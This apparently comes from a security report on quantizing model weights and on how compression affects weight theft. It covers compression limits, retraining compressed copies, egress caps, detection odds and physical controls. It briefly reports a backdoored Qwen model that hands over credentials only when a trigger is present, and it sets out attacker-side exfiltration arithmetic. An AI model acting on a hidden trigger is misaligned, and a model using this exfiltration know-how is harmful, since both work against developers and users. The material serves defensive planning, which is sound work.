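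Even tests on the copy can miss behaviour that needs a trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a backdoored Qwen model that handed over project credentials only when its trigger was present. It also reports joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's protections while leaving its task performance intact. They write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The team therefore has to use signatures to verify where the source weights came from before it quantizes them.

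### Tests to repeat on every copy

Whenever the stored weights change, the rounding errors change too, and the results for an earlier copy no longer settle the matter. This applies to a new format, a different choice of unquantized layers, new calibration text, or a new version of the conversion software that produces a different file. Every such copy needs:

- layer errors and divergence from the source, on text that the job did not use for calibration
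- a difficult reasoning or coding test and an agentic test, with the activation and cache precision planned for service
- refusal tests on harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests, compared prompt by prompt with the source
- the original unlearning tests, if the source went through unlearning.

Broad knowledge and long-context tests can wait until a copy has passed the task and refusal tests, but they should still come before release. A byte-for-byte duplicate needs no new tests if it runs with the same software and settings. Changing the precision of the activations or the cache can change the answers even though the file is identical, so the task and refusal tests have to be run again.

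Kadadekar's and Kaya's refusal studies only cover models up to about seven billion parameters, and the accuracy results for larger models come mostly from the models' developers. None of these studies compares a closed frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with a quantized copy of it. The developer of such a model has to run that comparison, and a reviewer should ask for the results instead of accepting scores from an open model quantized to the same format.

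## How much further weights can be compressed

A developer needs a quantized copy to run quickly, so its format must suit the chip that runs it. A thief can accept a file that takes days to unpack and needs retraining before it works. The smallest file worth stealing may therefore be smaller than any a developer would serve, and a defender who limits outgoing data has to estimate how much smaller.

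### Compression without loss

Lossless compression returns every weight exactly. It gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. If four values have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, codes of one, two, three and three bits average 1.75 bits per value, whereas fixed-length codes take two. If a compressor codes each value separately, its average cannot fall below the entropy,

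H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

added up over all the values, where p is the probability of each. In this example the entropy is also 1.75 bits.

BF16 weights compress because their exponents are predictable. The sign bit and seven mantissa bits are nearly random, but most weights in a model are similar in size, so they share a few exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that seven of the 256 possible exponents cover 96.4% of the weights in Llama-3-8B. In the models it examined, the eight exponent bits had an entropy of only 2.57–2.74 bits. Together with the eight sign and mantissa bits, that makes about 10.6 bits of information per weight, which limits lossless compression to a factor of about 1.5. *NeuralZip* (2026) found slightly higher exponent entropies, up to 3.35 bits, in other models. *LCT* (2026) calculates 10.46 bits for random Gaussian numbers rounded to BF16, so trained weights look about as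 random as Gaussian noise.

At 10.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model shrinks from 2,000 GB to about 1,330 GB, which is still more than twice the size of a four-bit copy. FP8 weights can be compressed less. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the exponent's entropy at no more than 2.67 bits for Gaussian weights, so an E4M3 weight should need about 6.7 bits instead of eight.

Lossless compression also works on a four-bit copy. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) found that AWQ and SmoothQuant copies take up 1.1 to 1.3 times as much space as their entropy requires. An INT4 copy at 4.125 bits per parameter could therefore shrink to between 3.2 and 3.8 bits. The study's headline figure of tenfold compression comes from INT4 and FP4 without group scales. Four-bit weights that compress tenfold contain only 0.4 bits of information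 each, which means that roughly nine in ten have the same value. Such coarse rounding has probably ruined the model already, so the tenfold figure is weak evidence of how far working copies can be compressed.

### Two and three bits per weight

Smaller files have to discard information. For independent Gaussian weights, storing R bits per weight leaves a mean squared error of at least 2^(−2R) times the weights' variance. Each bit removed quadruples this minimum, which is 0.4% of the variance at four bits, 6.25% at two bits and 25% at one.

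Rounding every weight separately does not reach this minimum. Most methods that work at two bits round groups of weights together, after a rotation that makes the weights look more Gaussian. *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a rotation and reported the first usable two-bit language models. Its successor, QuIP#, replaces each group of eight weights with one of 65,536 patterns, which takes 16 bits, or two per weight. AQLM, a rival method, learns its patterns from the model.

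*QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) handles much longer groups by reading the file through a sliding window. In its smallest example, the window is two bits wide and moves one bit per weight, and the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The bits 0010110 decode to 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Each weight after the first takes one bit, yet the grid has four values instead of two. Each value restricts the next, however, so the converter must search for the best sequence as a whole. On Gaussian numbers at two bits, the best separate rounding leaves an error of 11.8% of the variance, QuIP# leaves 8.9% and QTIP leaves 6.9%. The minimum possible is 6.25%.

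The table gives QTIP's results at 16, three and two bits. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Perplexity (16, 3 and 2 bits) | ARC-Challenge (16, 3 and 2 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, instruction-tuned | 1.70, 2.05, 3.29 | 61.6, 61.5, 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 3.52, 4.12, 5.08 | 56.7, 55.1, 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 6.50, 6.80, 7.82 | 51.6, 50.4, 45.1 |
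| Llama-3-70B, base version | 2.59, 3.18, 4.97 | 60.5, 48.6, 28.0 |

The two-bit copy of the largest model scored less than a point lower on ARC-Challenge than Meta's own version, which is partly in FP8, but its perplexity was almost twice as high. The compressed base version of Llama-3-70B did little better than guessing, so size alone doesn't prevent severe losses from compression.

Multiple-choice scores can also stay steady when a model loses much of its reasoning ability. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, tested their two-bit method on Qwen3-1.7B with parts of the method left out. The average over seven multiple-choice tasks stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. The full method, which includes some retraining, worked well on the larger Qwen3-14B. It reduced the model from 29.5 GB in BF16 to 3.74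 GB, which is 7.9 times smaller and averages two bits per parameter, while the MATH-500 score fell from 97.5 to 94.8.

Such averages have to cover the whole file, because a model labeled "2-bit" can take more than two bits per parameter. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, one publisher's 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B take between 2.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter because they keep sensitive layers at higher precision.

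Results for mixture-of-experts models differ. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) applies its rounding method to models as large as Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and describes low-bit copies of such models as close to lossless. *GEMQ* (2026) reports much heavier losses for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters. The original averaged 64.2 over seven tasks, while the best copy averaged 60.7 with experts at 2.5 bits and 53.8 at two bits. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25, the original scored 54.9 and all three two-bit copies scored below 30.

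Better rounding alone probably cannot compress weights much further. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that its method needs at most about a quarter of a bit per weight more than the theoretical minimum for the same layer error, assuming Gaussian weights and small errors. With this method, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B still rose from 9.76 to 13.59 at two bits per weight and to 30.47 at one.

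Compressing a model below one bit per weight also means losing some of the weights' signs. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) found that the signs in trained networks look random, so storing them exactly takes one bit each. Some methods go below one bit despite this loss, such as *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reaches half a bit per weight with what its abstract calls tolerable degradation. *ShamAN-Q* (2026), which also presents a method for compressing below one bit, describes four-bit quantization as well established and two-bit as still maturing.

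These limits apply to copies that have to resemble the original weights, whereas a retrained model only has to be capable. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot usefully go below 1.58 bits per weight, which allows three possible values. That argument applies to models that run on their low-bit weights, but a thief can convert the weights back to 16 bits before retraining.

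### Compression followed by retraining

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed two small open models, restored the weights to full size and retrained them without requiring the result to fit back into the compressed format. They retrained Qwen2-1.5B on a billion tokens and Qwen2-7B on only 50 million.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than BF16 | MMLU | Perplexity relative to the original |
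|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 1.95 |

The last column converts the study's reported losses on web text into perplexities. In the study's own table, "low compression" refers to the smallest files and "high compression" to the largest, the reverse of the usual meaning.

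A compression method that looks useless for serving a model can still preserve much of what a thief wants. At 1.15 bits per parameter, AQLM's copy of Qwen2-1.5B scored 23.5 on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the retrained copy scored 54.9. Random weights given the same retraining reached only 25.6, so the ability came from the compressed weights, not the new training text. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training.

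The results for Qwen2-7B are much weaker. At about 1.5 bits it takes 1.3 GB and scored 48.5, less than the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. That smaller model scored 55.5 when compressed to 2.03 bits, where it takes roughly 0.4 GB. At three bits, the retrained copy of Qwen2-7B did no better than AQLM, which scored 65.6.

Retraining may explain the difference, because Qwen2-7B received less than 1/90 as much per parameter as Qwen2-1.5B. The two models also differ in size, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and retraining. Nobody has established how much retraining a frontier model would need. At Qwen2-1.5B's ratio of tokens to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 670 billion tokens. A budget of 0.01% of a 20-trillion-token training text would be only two billion. A thief would also need enough hardware to train the model at full size.

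### Is the reduction really 16 to 100 times?

Brown and colleagues claim in their abstract that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The result closest to 16 times is the 1.15-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B, which is 13.9 times smaller than the BF16 version. It lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but its perplexity was 51% higher. Sukthanker and Cameron's tests suggest that its reasoning may have suffered more than its MMLU score. Brown and colleagues report no tests of reasoning or agentic work.

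The starting point also inflates the figure. An NVFP4 copy already takes 4.5 bits per parameter, so if a defender already plans for the theft of a four-bit copy, compressing to 1.15 bits makes the stolen weights about four times smaller than planned.

A hundredfold reduction would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, far below the smallest size at which the study measured capability. The study's evidence for this range is a graph showing that weight error for Llama-3-70B stays very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues say they ran no full evaluations on the Llama 3 models because of limited resources.

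Weight error is weak evidence at this size. For independent Gaussian weights, the smallest possible error at 0.1 bits per weight is 2^(−0.2), or 87% of the variance, compared with 100% if every weight is replaced with zero. The graph shows squared error instead of its share of the variance, so a model with small weights can appear to have a tiny error after losing almost all the information in its weights. Real weights could have structure that a compressor might exploit, but Sakai and Ichikawa found none in the signs they examined. If signs behave like coin tosses, even a perfect 0.1-bit file would get about 32% of them wrong.

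The study's other evidence below half a bit is inconsistent. It comes from retraining compressed models from Pythia, a family of small open models. In the main text, losses start to climb steeply at about 0.1 bits, but a caption gives 0.5–0.6 bits for the smallest of these models and describes the trend for larger ones as less clear.

The upper figure is also new. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a 2024 workshop version of the work, claimed a reduction of "up to 16×". No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, the vendor Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the 2026 study, lists no documented reproduction.

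Other work supports the general idea at higher bit rates. Sukthanker and Cameron's two-bit Qwen3-14B kept most of its mathematical ability with retraining. *LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better two-bit models than earlier methods produced, using only 0.1–10% as much training data. Neither result shows that a large model would still work at one bit.

### Making weights harder to compress

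A developer might try to train a model so that its weights are hard to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlated rows in its weight matrices. If Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between rows i and j, the penalty is the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different rows. Correlated rows help predict each other, so removing the correlations should make the weights harder to compress.

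The penalty made compressed weights 3–10% larger. A file at 1.15 bits per parameter would grow to between 1.18 and 1.27 bits, which would barely help the defender. The researchers measured the effect by weight error in one small model, and the gains were noisy. The increase might be even smaller for a thief who retrains the weights.

A penalty may not make weights much harder to compress, because ordinary weights already look close to random and no penalty can make them more than random. A method that did prevent heavy compression could also damage the developer's own four-bit copy. Developers can at least avoid making compression easier. Sakai and Ichikawa describe a way of training a network from scratch that makes the signs of its weights compressible, and a developer can choose not to use it.

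Compressing a model's legitimate text output may help the defender more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that text is intrinsically more compressible than weights, so compressing that output allows a tighter egress limit.

### A size to plan for

The ranges below are an editorial judgement based on this evidence, and no source proposes them. They are in bits per parameter because not every source model is in BF16.

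| Planning case | Bits per parameter | Size of one trillion parameters | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantized copy | 4–4.5 | 500–563 GB | Common formats that run without retraining |
| Default for theft | 2–2.5 | 250–313 GB | Several published methods and tests on models of up to 405 billion parameters |
| Cautious case | 1 | 125 GB | Retraining results on one model with 1.5 billion parameters |

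Two bits per weight is the figure a reviewer should use when a single number is needed. Two-bit copies can lose a lot of accuracy, but some large models have stayed useful at that size, and a thief may be able to recover some of the lost accuracy. Compression can also be fast. *Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a 70-billion-parameter model in less than ten minutes without calibration data.

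The one-bit case suits defences against SL4 and SL5 attackers, who could retrain a model extensively. It is based more on possible progress in compression than on results demonstrated with a large model. Lifar and colleagues cite two studies of how much knowledge a parameter can hold, which found 2.2 and 3.6 bits. If a model used close to that capacity, compressing it to one bit per parameter would lose a lot of its knowledge, and retraining on public text might not restore the knowledge that made it worth stealing.

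Planning for 0.1 bits per parameter, or 12.5 GB per trillion parameters, would mean relying on a result that nobody has tested for capability. A developer can test one-bit compression inside the protected boundary by compressing its own model, retraining it and rerunning the dangerous-capability tests. If those capabilities survive, the one-bit size should become the default for that model.

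## What a smaller copy changes for transfer, storage and hardware

Moving a copy out of a protected system takes

time = size / rate,

where the rate is the amount of data that can leave per hour or per day. An egress limit lengthens this time by capping the rate, and quantization shortens it by reducing the size. The table gives transfer times for a model with one trillion parameters, first under a cap of 100 GB per day and then on an uncapped link of 1 Gbit/s, which carries 450 GB per hour.

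| Copy | Size | At 100 GB per day | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,000 GB | 20 days | 4.4 hours |
| FP8 | 1,000 GB | 10 days | 2.2 hours |
| NVFP4 | 563 GB | 5.6 days | 75 minutes |
| Two bits per parameter | 250 GB | 2.5 days | 33 minutes |

Quantization helps a thief most where a cap exists. Taking the NVFP4 copy instead of the BF16 one saves two weeks under the cap but only about three hours on the open link. If a security team needs a week to notice an intruder and cut the connection, a thief under the cap could take 35% of the BF16 copy, or all of the NVFP4 copy with more than a day to spare. On the open link, the thief could take either copy within five hours.

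A developer shouldn't base the cap on the size of the files it stores, because an intruder who controls the servers could compress the BF16 weights before sending them. A cap that assumes 2,000 GB is therefore too loose even if no smaller copy exists. If an NVFP4 copy already exists, the intruder doesn't have to compress the weights, which takes computing power and might reveal the intrusion.

A reviewer can set a daily transfer cap by dividing the planning size by the time the team needs to detect and stop a theft. With the two-bit default of 250 GB and 30 days, the cap is 8.3 GB per day. All the sites that hold the weights have to share this cap, because if each of ten sites had its own 8.3 GB allowance, an intruder in all ten could copy the full 250 GB in three days.

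### Capping uploads below the size of the model

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that a limit on outgoing data could protect model weights because they are so large. A developer might be able to cap the total data leaving its inference servers below the size of the model, so that even an intruder with complete control of those servers could not send the weights out. Most other secrets are too small for a cap to protect. A password takes up a few bytes, and even a large company's source code may fit in a few gigabytes.

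The main difficulty is that customers' answers use the same connection, so the cap can't be lower than what customers need. The proposal therefore depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime. Greenblatt started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer whose best model was going to generate far more tokens than it had trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected a model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it trained on, and possibly fewer than it trained on.

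A trillion-parameter model would train on about 20 trillion tokens under this rule. If it generated the same number for customers, at two bytes each, it would send out 40 TB. That is 20 times the size of its BF16 weights and 160 times the size of a two-bit copy, so the text needs heavy compression before a cap can work. Greenblatt proposed using a second, weaker model whose theft would do little harm:

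1. The strong model runs only in an inner data centre. An outer data centre deals with customers, and both centres have the weaker model.
2. The outer centre sends each prompt inward with an ID number and, if the answer involves chance, a random seed.
3. The strong model writes an answer. The inner centre encodes it according to how well the weaker model predicts each token.
4. The outer centre receives the code and the ID, and uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the answer.

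The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂ p bits for a token that the weaker model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes ten. Greenblatt thought the average might fall to 0.1 bits per token if the developer trained the two models to agree. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would take up 250 GB, the same as the two-bit copy. Early tests on small models got below one bit per token but gave little reason to expect 0.1 without further measures. At one bit per token, the same tokens would take up 2,500 GB.

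The developer can reduce outgoing data further by keeping prompts, rejected drafts and any reasoning that customers don't see inside the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit. Greenblatt also suggested putting several independent meters on the outgoing fibre and using a cable that physically cannot carry more than the permitted rate.

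In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security. Greenblatt later called the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers were moving towards smaller models that do more computing per answer, although much of that computing produces text that never has to leave the data centre. Not every developer has moved to smaller models; Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

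### Compressing the answers

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a developer could compress a model's answers. It reports compression ratios, the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means more compression. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic.

Among lossless methods, gzip reaches a ratio of about 0.33 on most text, and arithmetic coding with a language model reaches about 0.1 on text similar to the model's training data, such as Wikipedia. On chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues halved the compressed size, to a ratio of about 0.09, by adding adapters to the coding model, small sets of extra weights tuned to particular subjects. Choosing the adapter from the prompt alone kept nearly all of this gain. The customer receives the exact text, but the sender and the receiver must both run a language model.

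A developer can save more by having the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before encoding it, which gives a compression ratio of about 0.03. In tests on mathematics and coding, choosing more compressible answers did not reduce accuracy. But a customer who wanted a full explanation or a particular style would notice the difference.

The most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, answers the prompt and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers the questions, and Haiku revises its work. The inner data centre can also run Haiku and reproduce the questions, so only Opus's ten replies, one bit each, have to leave. On AIME, a mathematics contest, a full answer from Opus averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits before compression, so the ratio of bits sent to bits in the full answer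 was 0.0006. Across all the tests, this ratio ranged from 0.0006 to 0.004.

These ten bits often fail to convey the stronger model's answer. Among problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, the method corrected 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Part of this improvement comes from Haiku's extra reasoning, because Haiku also corrected some mistakes when it answered its own questions. It corrected 19% of these problems this way on GSM8K, compared with 23% when Opus answered, and 11% on AIME, compared with 7%. The method would also need a fallback for the answers it gets wrong. If it worked for half of the answers and the rest needed lossless coding at a ratio of 0.1, the overall ratio would be about 0.05.

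Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A cap just large enough for customers' needs would therefore delay a theft by about a day. The table applies each ratio to the daily 1 TB of text and shows how long it would take to transfer a copy of the trillion-parameter model at the resulting rate.

| Treatment of the answers | Ratio | Data leaving per day | NVFP4 copy | Two-bit copy |
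|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13.5 hours | 6 hours |
| gzip | 0.33 | 330 GB | 1.7 days | 18 hours |
| Language-model coding | 0.1 | 100 GB | 5.6 days | 2.5 days |
| Brief rewriting, then coding | 0.03 | 30 GB | 19 days | 8 days |
| Ten questions, if they always worked | 0.0006–0.004 | 0.6–4 GB | 141–938 days | 63–417 days |

The estimate of 1 TB is uncertain. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and handled about a trillion tokens per day in November 2025. If each token takes two bytes, half the tokens are in answers and OpenAI has four times as much traffic, the result should be 4 TB. If only a tenth of the tokens are in answers, as one commenter suggested, it falls to 0.8 TB. The same commenter put both the daily output of a data centre and the size of a frontier model at 1–10 TB, so a thief could still take a model in about a day if the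 two are similar.

Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole connection would block every customer, and that the company would notice long before the day ended. How much a thief can take quietly depends on the spare capacity the cap leaves for busy periods. If the cap were 20% above a daily average of 1 TB, the thief could take 200 GB per day without displacing anyone and would need 2.8 days for the NVFP4 copy or ten for the BF16 one. Rinberg agreed and described the cap as a way to gain time for monitoring and response.

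### How long could a slow theft go unnoticed?

Brown and colleagues modelled a theft in which the intruder can use only part of the outgoing traffic. If S is the size of the compressed copy, V is the volume the intruder can use per day and p is the daily chance of detection, then

- the theft takes T = S / V days
- the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3,600 GB at 16 bits per parameter. For a service that sends only text, they assume the intruder can transfer at most 0.6 GB per day and has a 0.1% daily chance of being caught. In the table, the two-bit row and the columns for other detection rates use the same formulas with different assumptions.

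| Copy | Time needed | Undetected at 0.01% a day | Undetected at 0.1% a day | Undetected at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 3,600 GB | 6,000 days | 55% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| A quarter of the size, 900 GB | 1,500 days | 86% | 22% | Almost 0% |
| Two bits per parameter, 450 GB | 750 days | 93% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 1/32 of the size, 113 GB | 188 days | 98% | 83% | 15% |

The detection rate matters as much as the compression. Brown and colleagues call their value of 0.1% a day highly situational, and they offer no data from real intrusions to support it. At 1% a day, even the smallest copy would probably be detected on its way out.

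They also assume that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the intruder sends, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In their model, sending more each day only helps the intruder, because it leaves fewer days on which the defender might notice. If the chance of detection instead rose in proportion to the daily volume, sending data faster would gain the intruder almost nothing, because doubling the daily volume would halve the number of days but about double the risk on each. The size of the copy would then determine the overall risk, so compression would still reduce it.

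The 83% figure depends on compressing the weights to half a bit per parameter, which Brown and colleagues say "stresses our method". Near that level, their small test model was clearly worse even after retraining. At two bits, which is more defensible, the chance of success is 47%. But Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. If a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model is enough to be dangerous, as RAND fears, a thief could steal enough in a quarter of the time.

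A theft that takes years can also finish only if the developer keeps using the same model for that long. If the developer replaced its model annually, the 1,500-day theft would end with about a quarter of the file copied. The developer can also change the weights without changing the model's answers. Greenblatt suggested regularly reordering the model's internal units so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a related scheme and found that an attacker could easily undo it for a single layer, but that restoring the whole model was much harder.

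The type of output can matter more than the format or the compression. If the service also sends each user one image a day, the volume the intruder can use grows 51-fold, and stealing the uncompressed weights takes 118 days instead of 6,000. Adding half an hour of audio per user cuts that to six days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the image and audio systems, so that a cap sized for text can protect the weights.

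### The limits that experts propose

RAND's benchmark for SL4 limits how much data can leave the protected system across all its network connections to the outside world. Hardware must enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth, so that an intruder cannot disable it in software. RAND suggests a total of 5% of the weights' size per year but says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For a 2,000 GB model, that is 100 GB per year, or 274 MB per day. At that rate, transferring the BF16 copy out would take 20 years, the NVFP4 copy 5.6 years and the two-bit copy 2.5 years.

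A large public service could hardly work within such a limit. Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB per day is 3,650 times the limit, and even ten bits per answer would total at least twice the limit. Dividing the traffic among many sites would help, but each site would need its own copy of the weights. A limit this tight is more realistic for a research site or a model with few users.

SL3 is less demanding because its output limit covers only some ways of working with the weights. One option lets approved researchers run their own code as long as total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND's example is an interface that returns up to 400 KB per hour, or 3.5 GB per year. RAND gives this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is actually about 890, so an engineer should calculate the setting from the hourly amount.

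RAND also suggests giving each researcher 1 GB of output per month and allowing up to 50 accounts. If every account used its full allowance, 600 GB could leave in a year, more than the size of an NVFP4 copy of a trillion-parameter model. The individual quotas therefore need a lower shared limit, such as the 1% limit.

To allow for compression, RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. For the BF16 version of a trillion-parameter model, that gives 200 GB, close to the two-bit planning figure. For the NVFP4 version of the same model, it gives 56 GB, or 0.45 bits per parameter. Calculating the limit from the number of parameters avoids this inconsistency.

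The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm it. Given the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different systems, because a cap can be very tight where people need only short answers or test scores but has to be loose where a model serves millions of customers or produces video.

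The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives no figure for its physical cap, so each organisation has to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time. The draft explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, the organisation needs other controls. Quantization makes this assumption harder to meet because it shrinks the weights but not the outputs.

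The cap also slows the developer's own transfers. Under the draft, each enclave must stay within one facility, and a file too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. A quantized copy is easier to carry, but sending it to another enclave still requires a guarded delivery. The constraint is more serious for training across several sites, which may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging training updates by physical delivery once a day, but they call it speculative and leave the question open.

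At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, says it limits egress bandwidth. In May 2025, it listed these controls among the protections it had introduced under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 security measures target non-state attackers. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), the limits on outgoing traffic are meant to stop anyone from stealing the complete weights. Anthropic said it still expected to reach sufficiently tight limits.

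*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also reports that Anthropic uses egress limits, citing the company. It recommends combining them with a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but it describes a goal for 2028 or 2029 and doesn't record which controls either company has in place.

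### When bandwidth is not the obstacle

A network cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A pocket-sized drive that writes 1 GB per second could store the NVFP4 copy in under ten minutes and the BF16 copy in 33 minutes, so quantization makes little difference to a thief who can reach the machine. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their model, and Greenblatt's 25% estimate also excludes physical theft.

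The defence is to control ports, devices and people. At SL4, RAND recommends removing USB ports or sealing them with epoxy, and banning phones, laptops and memory sticks from the area around the protected system. One or two people should not be able to reach the machines without further approval. Greenblatt would also give the data centre a single entrance and search everyone who leaves, although a search may miss unusual storage devices.

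Some insiders can copy weights as part of their job, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND would limit this ability to 20 people at SL3 and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. Developers don't always claim to stop every insider. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, but a 2025 revision excludes sophisticated insiders whether or not they work for a state.

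Cloud storage can create another way around the cap. If a developer limits only the connection from its inference servers, a thief who gains access to a backup elsewhere in the same cloud may never use that connection. Inside a data centre, a 100 Gbit/s link carries the NVFP4 copy in 45 seconds and the BF16 copy in 160 seconds. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. The reviewer therefore needs to know where every copy is stored and which connections lead out of each location.

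An intruder may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt points out that someone who has taken over the servers could use the model there, without the developer's monitoring. Such use is less harmful than permanent possession of the weights because the developer can end it, but an egress limit alone won't prevent it.

### Running a stolen copy

Once the weights have left the developer's systems, a smaller copy also needs less hardware to run. The table uses servers with eight GPUs of 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB of memory per server. The last column shows the memory left for handling requests.

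| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Size | Servers needed | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,000 GB | 2 | 256 GB |
| FP8, with 32-bit block scales | 1,031 GB | 1 | 97 GB |
| NVFP4 | 563 GB | 1 | 565 GB |
| Two bits per parameter | 250 GB | 1 | 878 GB |

The NVFP4 copy fits on one server with half the memory free, while the BF16 copy needs two, which have to exchange activations for every token. Halving the hardware makes a theft more useful to a small group but is unlikely to matter to a state. A thief could also use fewer GPUs by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory, though answers would be slower.

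When a BF16 model spans two servers, each holds about half of the weights. After conversion to NVFP4, the model fits on one server, so every server that runs it holds a complete copy, and the loss of one machine can expose the whole model. However, the developer needs fewer machines for the same work and can keep the weights within a single locked server.

Heavier compression saves the thief transfer time but may require much more hardware later. A one-bit copy is only 125 GB, but it probably needs retraining before it works well. Ordinary full training uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For a trillion parameters that is 16,000 GB, or 15 of these servers, before counting activations. Training only a small adapter would take far less memory, but nobody has shown that this could repair a frontier model compressed to one bit. Under the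 100 GB cap, a thief with a single server would therefore do better to spend 5.6 days taking the NVFP4 copy than 30 hours taking a one-bit copy. A state with a large computing cluster could take the one-bit copy and retrain it.

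## Running the job without handing anyone the weights

A developer can quantize a secret model without letting any engineer read its weights. A fixed program converts the model inside the protected boundary and sends the copy straight to the servers' encrypted storage, and the engineer receives a report of at most 10 MB. No public standard seems to describe such a job. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have published rules for weights in general, and *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains how to protect weights while a model answers requests. The design below extends these rules to quantization.

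### From request to report

1. The engineer develops the recipe (the format, the rounding method and the layers to leave in 16 bits) on an open-weight model or a small internal one.
2. The engineer submits a request that names the source weights, the format, the calibration set and the destination. A second person approves it.
3. A fixed, reviewed and signed program starts inside the protected boundary.
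4. The calibration data enters the boundary, and the program converts the model.
5. The program encrypts the quantized copy and writes it to the serving store, its only permitted destination.
6. A small report in a fixed format leaves the boundary.

The table separates the published rules behind each step from the parts that extend them.

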